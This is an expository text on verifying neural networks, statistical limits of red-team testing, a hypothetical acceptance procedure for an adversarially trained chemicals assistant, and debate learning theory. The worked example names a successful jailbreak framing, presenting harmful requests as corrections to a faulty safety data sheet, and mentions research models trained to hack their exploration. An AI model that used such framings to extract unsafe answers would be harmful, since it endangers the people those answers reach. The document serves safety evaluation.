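The ranges are often too wide to settle the question. For example, a network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and output 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which should always be positive. Each of the last two terms can reach 1, so simple bounds allow an output of −0.5, even though the two terms cannot both be positive. If the verifier checks negative and positive x separately, it finds a minimum of 0.5 in each half, which completes the proof. This splitting is called branch and bound, and in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every neuron that needs a split.

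A barrier function B(x) can prove that a controlled system never fails. It must be negative in every failed state, and whenever B(x) is at least 0, it must still be at least 0 after the next step. Suppose a system fails if its position x is more than 1 from a target at 0, and each step replaces x with 0.5x + d, where the disturbance d is between −0.2 and 0.2. With B(x) = 1 − |x|, any safe state leads to one within 0.7 of the target, so the system stays safe forever. A Lyapunov function is similar but shrinks at every step, which proves that the system also approaches its target. The value function learned for a robot safety filter could serve as a barrier only after someone proved that it meets the two barrier conditions.

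An annual competition tests tools for such proofs. The table lists some of the problems it set, taken from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tools did not necessarily solve these problems.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | A Lyapunov condition holds |
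| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Similar sentences get the right label |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Pixel changes of 1/255 don't alter the label |
| Image generator with its discriminator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The pictured vehicle is at the requested distance |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label |

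Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The generator can be large because only five inputs vary, whereas the transformers have two or three layers because their designers found larger ones too hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again compares tools on scalability and speed.

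Each proof also depends on how its designers stated the problem. A small neural network approximates the quadrotor's physics, so the proof applies to a real quadrotor only as far as that network is accurate. In the image generator's case, the discriminator estimates the vehicle's distance, so a proof would not rule out an image whose distance the discriminator estimates incorrectly.

Verification tools can have bugs too. In one benchmark, every problem has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is probably the result of a bug. Kaulen and colleagues also include a tool that can report a property as proven after only sampling inputs. This approach is "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description.

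### Why these proofs do not extend to open-ended text

Robustness proofs for image classifiers work because a small box around an image contains every allowed change. A reworded prompt can differ from the original in every token, and there are far too many possible prompts to check. Safety is also harder to state precisely than the condition that a label stays the same, because someone or something has to judge whether an answer is safe. If the judge is another network, a proof would cover only that network's verdicts. A language model also runs once for every token it writes and feeds each token back in, so a change to an early token can alter all the later ones.

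The sentence classifier in the table shows how much designers have to simplify. A separate language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The benchmark's designers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems, but a verified filter would not make the larger model's answers safe.

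The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes in its alignment agenda that full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". It proposes combining theoretical guarantees with experimental evidence.

### What repeated tests can establish

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. With one failure it is 0.16%, and with three it is 0.26%.

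This bound applies only to the distribution of attacks that the evaluator sampled, so it is not an upper bound on exploitability. Suppose one prompt always works but makes up only one in 100,000 attacks in that distribution. A test of 3,000 attacks would miss it 97% of the time, yet an attacker who knows the prompt can send it every time.

The trials must also be independent. If an evaluator makes 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. Choosing among models after the test also weakens the bound. If a developer tests five checkpoints and ships one that had no failures, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.15% after a standard correction for five tests.

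Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. A safety claim should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

### An acceptance procedure

For a language model, a developer can't certify a useful upper bound, but can set a test that the model might fail and agree in advance to abide by the result. The developer should write down seven things before training starts:

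1. **The claim.** One sentence about the model people will use, with a maximum failure rate.
2. **The opponent class.** What attackers can send, what they can see, and how much compute and how many attempts they have.
3. **The checkpoint rule.** How to choose the weights to ship, using data that the final test does not reuse.
4. **The seeds.** How many times to repeat the whole training run from different random starts. This shows whether the training method is reliable or one run was lucky.
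5. **The fresh-adversary budget.** How many new attackers to train against each frozen model, from which starting points and with how much compute. An undefended model serves as a control.
6. **The threshold.** The number of failures that leads to rejection, and whether one successful attacker is enough.
7. **What voids the result.** Further training can reopen old weaknesses. New tools expose the model to instructions hidden in web pages and files. Multi-turn use lets attackers split a request into harmless-looking parts. Any of these changes requires a new test.

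Suppose a chemicals supplier trains a customer assistant with 7 billion parameters against an attacking model. The supplier claims that no attacker in a specified class gets unsafe answers to more than 2% of harmful requests, with one attempt per request. Attackers in this class may send single prompts of up to 2,048 tokens and use up to 500 GPU-hours of training. They can query the assistant but cannot see its weights.

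The developer runs training three times, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. From each run, the developer chooses the checkpoint that gives the fewest unsafe answers to 1,000 held-out attacks, among those that answer at least 95% of harmless questions. The checkpoint chosen from the first run is the candidate for release. Four new attackers then train against each of the three chosen checkpoints, and each attacker makes 1,000 attempts on unused requests. The developer rejects the model if any attacker draws more than 12 unsafe answers, because 12 in 1,000 puts the 95% upper bound on an attacker's success rate just below 2%.

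The table shows the number of unsafe answers.

| Model | Fixed test (3,000 attacks) | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (to ship) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 118 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 6 | 131 | 4 | 5 |
| Undefended control | 870 | 640 | 655 | 611 | 702 |

The developer rejects the model from run 1. The fourth attacker succeeded against it 11.8% of the time by presenting each request as a correction to a faulty safety data sheet. Even the 95% lower bound on that attacker's success rate is about 10%, five times the claimed maximum. The model's perfect score on the fixed test doesn't change the decision, because the claim covers every attacker in the class.

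Run 2's pass is weak grounds for shipping it instead, because only two of the eight attackers trained against the other runs found the data-sheet weakness. If each new attacker has a one in four chance of finding it, four attackers would all miss it 32% of the time. The evaluators therefore try run 1's fourth attacker on run 2, and it draws 94 unsafe answers. The developer now rejects the training method as well as the model. With 11 new attackers per run, the chance of all of them missing this weakness would have been about 4%.

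The developer could train the assistant further to resist the data-sheet attack, but the new version would then need a full test with new attackers. Repeating only the old attack would be a mistake, as KataGo's results showed. If every attacker had stayed within the threshold, the developer could have said only that 12 searches of a stated size had found no attack that broke the limit.

### What official research agendas ask for

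UK AISI's alignment team wants to develop "ways of showing convergence". The team notes in its agenda that learning theory guarantees a near-optimal result only when the problem is convex. It hopes for more from singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the loss around the solutions that networks reach.

More specific questions appear in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of problems for outside researchers:

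- Can learning theory detect whether a model is at a local minimum?
- Is there a critical learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy?
- Do some learning algorithms provably reach an ε-equilibrium when opponents change every round, and how large is the worst-case shortfall?
- Can a developer keep the error rate at ε after deployment?
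- Can theory bound the remaining probability of a jailbreak?

The learning-rate question has no positive answer for games in general, because simultaneous training on the game xy does not converge at any learning rate. A positive answer would have to depend on some special feature of debate.

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for experiments, including deliberately training models to hack their exploration and testing what happens when one player is frozen while the other keeps learning. Jang and colleagues have since built models that hack their exploration. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the more basic question of which solution concept suits AI systems that can make credible commitments to one another.

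Recent theory partly answers these questions for debate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent follows a fixed sampling rule that limits how often any dishonest prover can win, however that prover was trained, so the opponent does not need to converge. This limit still assumes that the human judges the final subclaim correctly.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' total regret. Exactly one debater loses each round, and the opponent's loss adds no regret if the solver gave the right answer with an argument that no reply could defeat. The total regret equals the number of all other rounds, which include every round with a wrong answer. If the average regrets over 10,000 questions are 0.01 for the solver and 0.02 for the opponent, at most 300 answers are wrong.

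The bound covers the answers given during training, so the developer doesn't need to average strategies or reach an equilibrium. But it assumes a judge who never errs, and the developer can't measure the opponent's regret without knowing which losses were unavoidable. The regret limits must again come from a theorem about the learning algorithm.

Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension", d, for debaters that cooperate. It equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case. If the judge gives up to k wrong verdicts, a randomised strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. With d = 5 and up to ten wrong verdicts, the limit is 800. Calculating d requires a complete list of the ways the judge might decide, which nobody has for a human judge.
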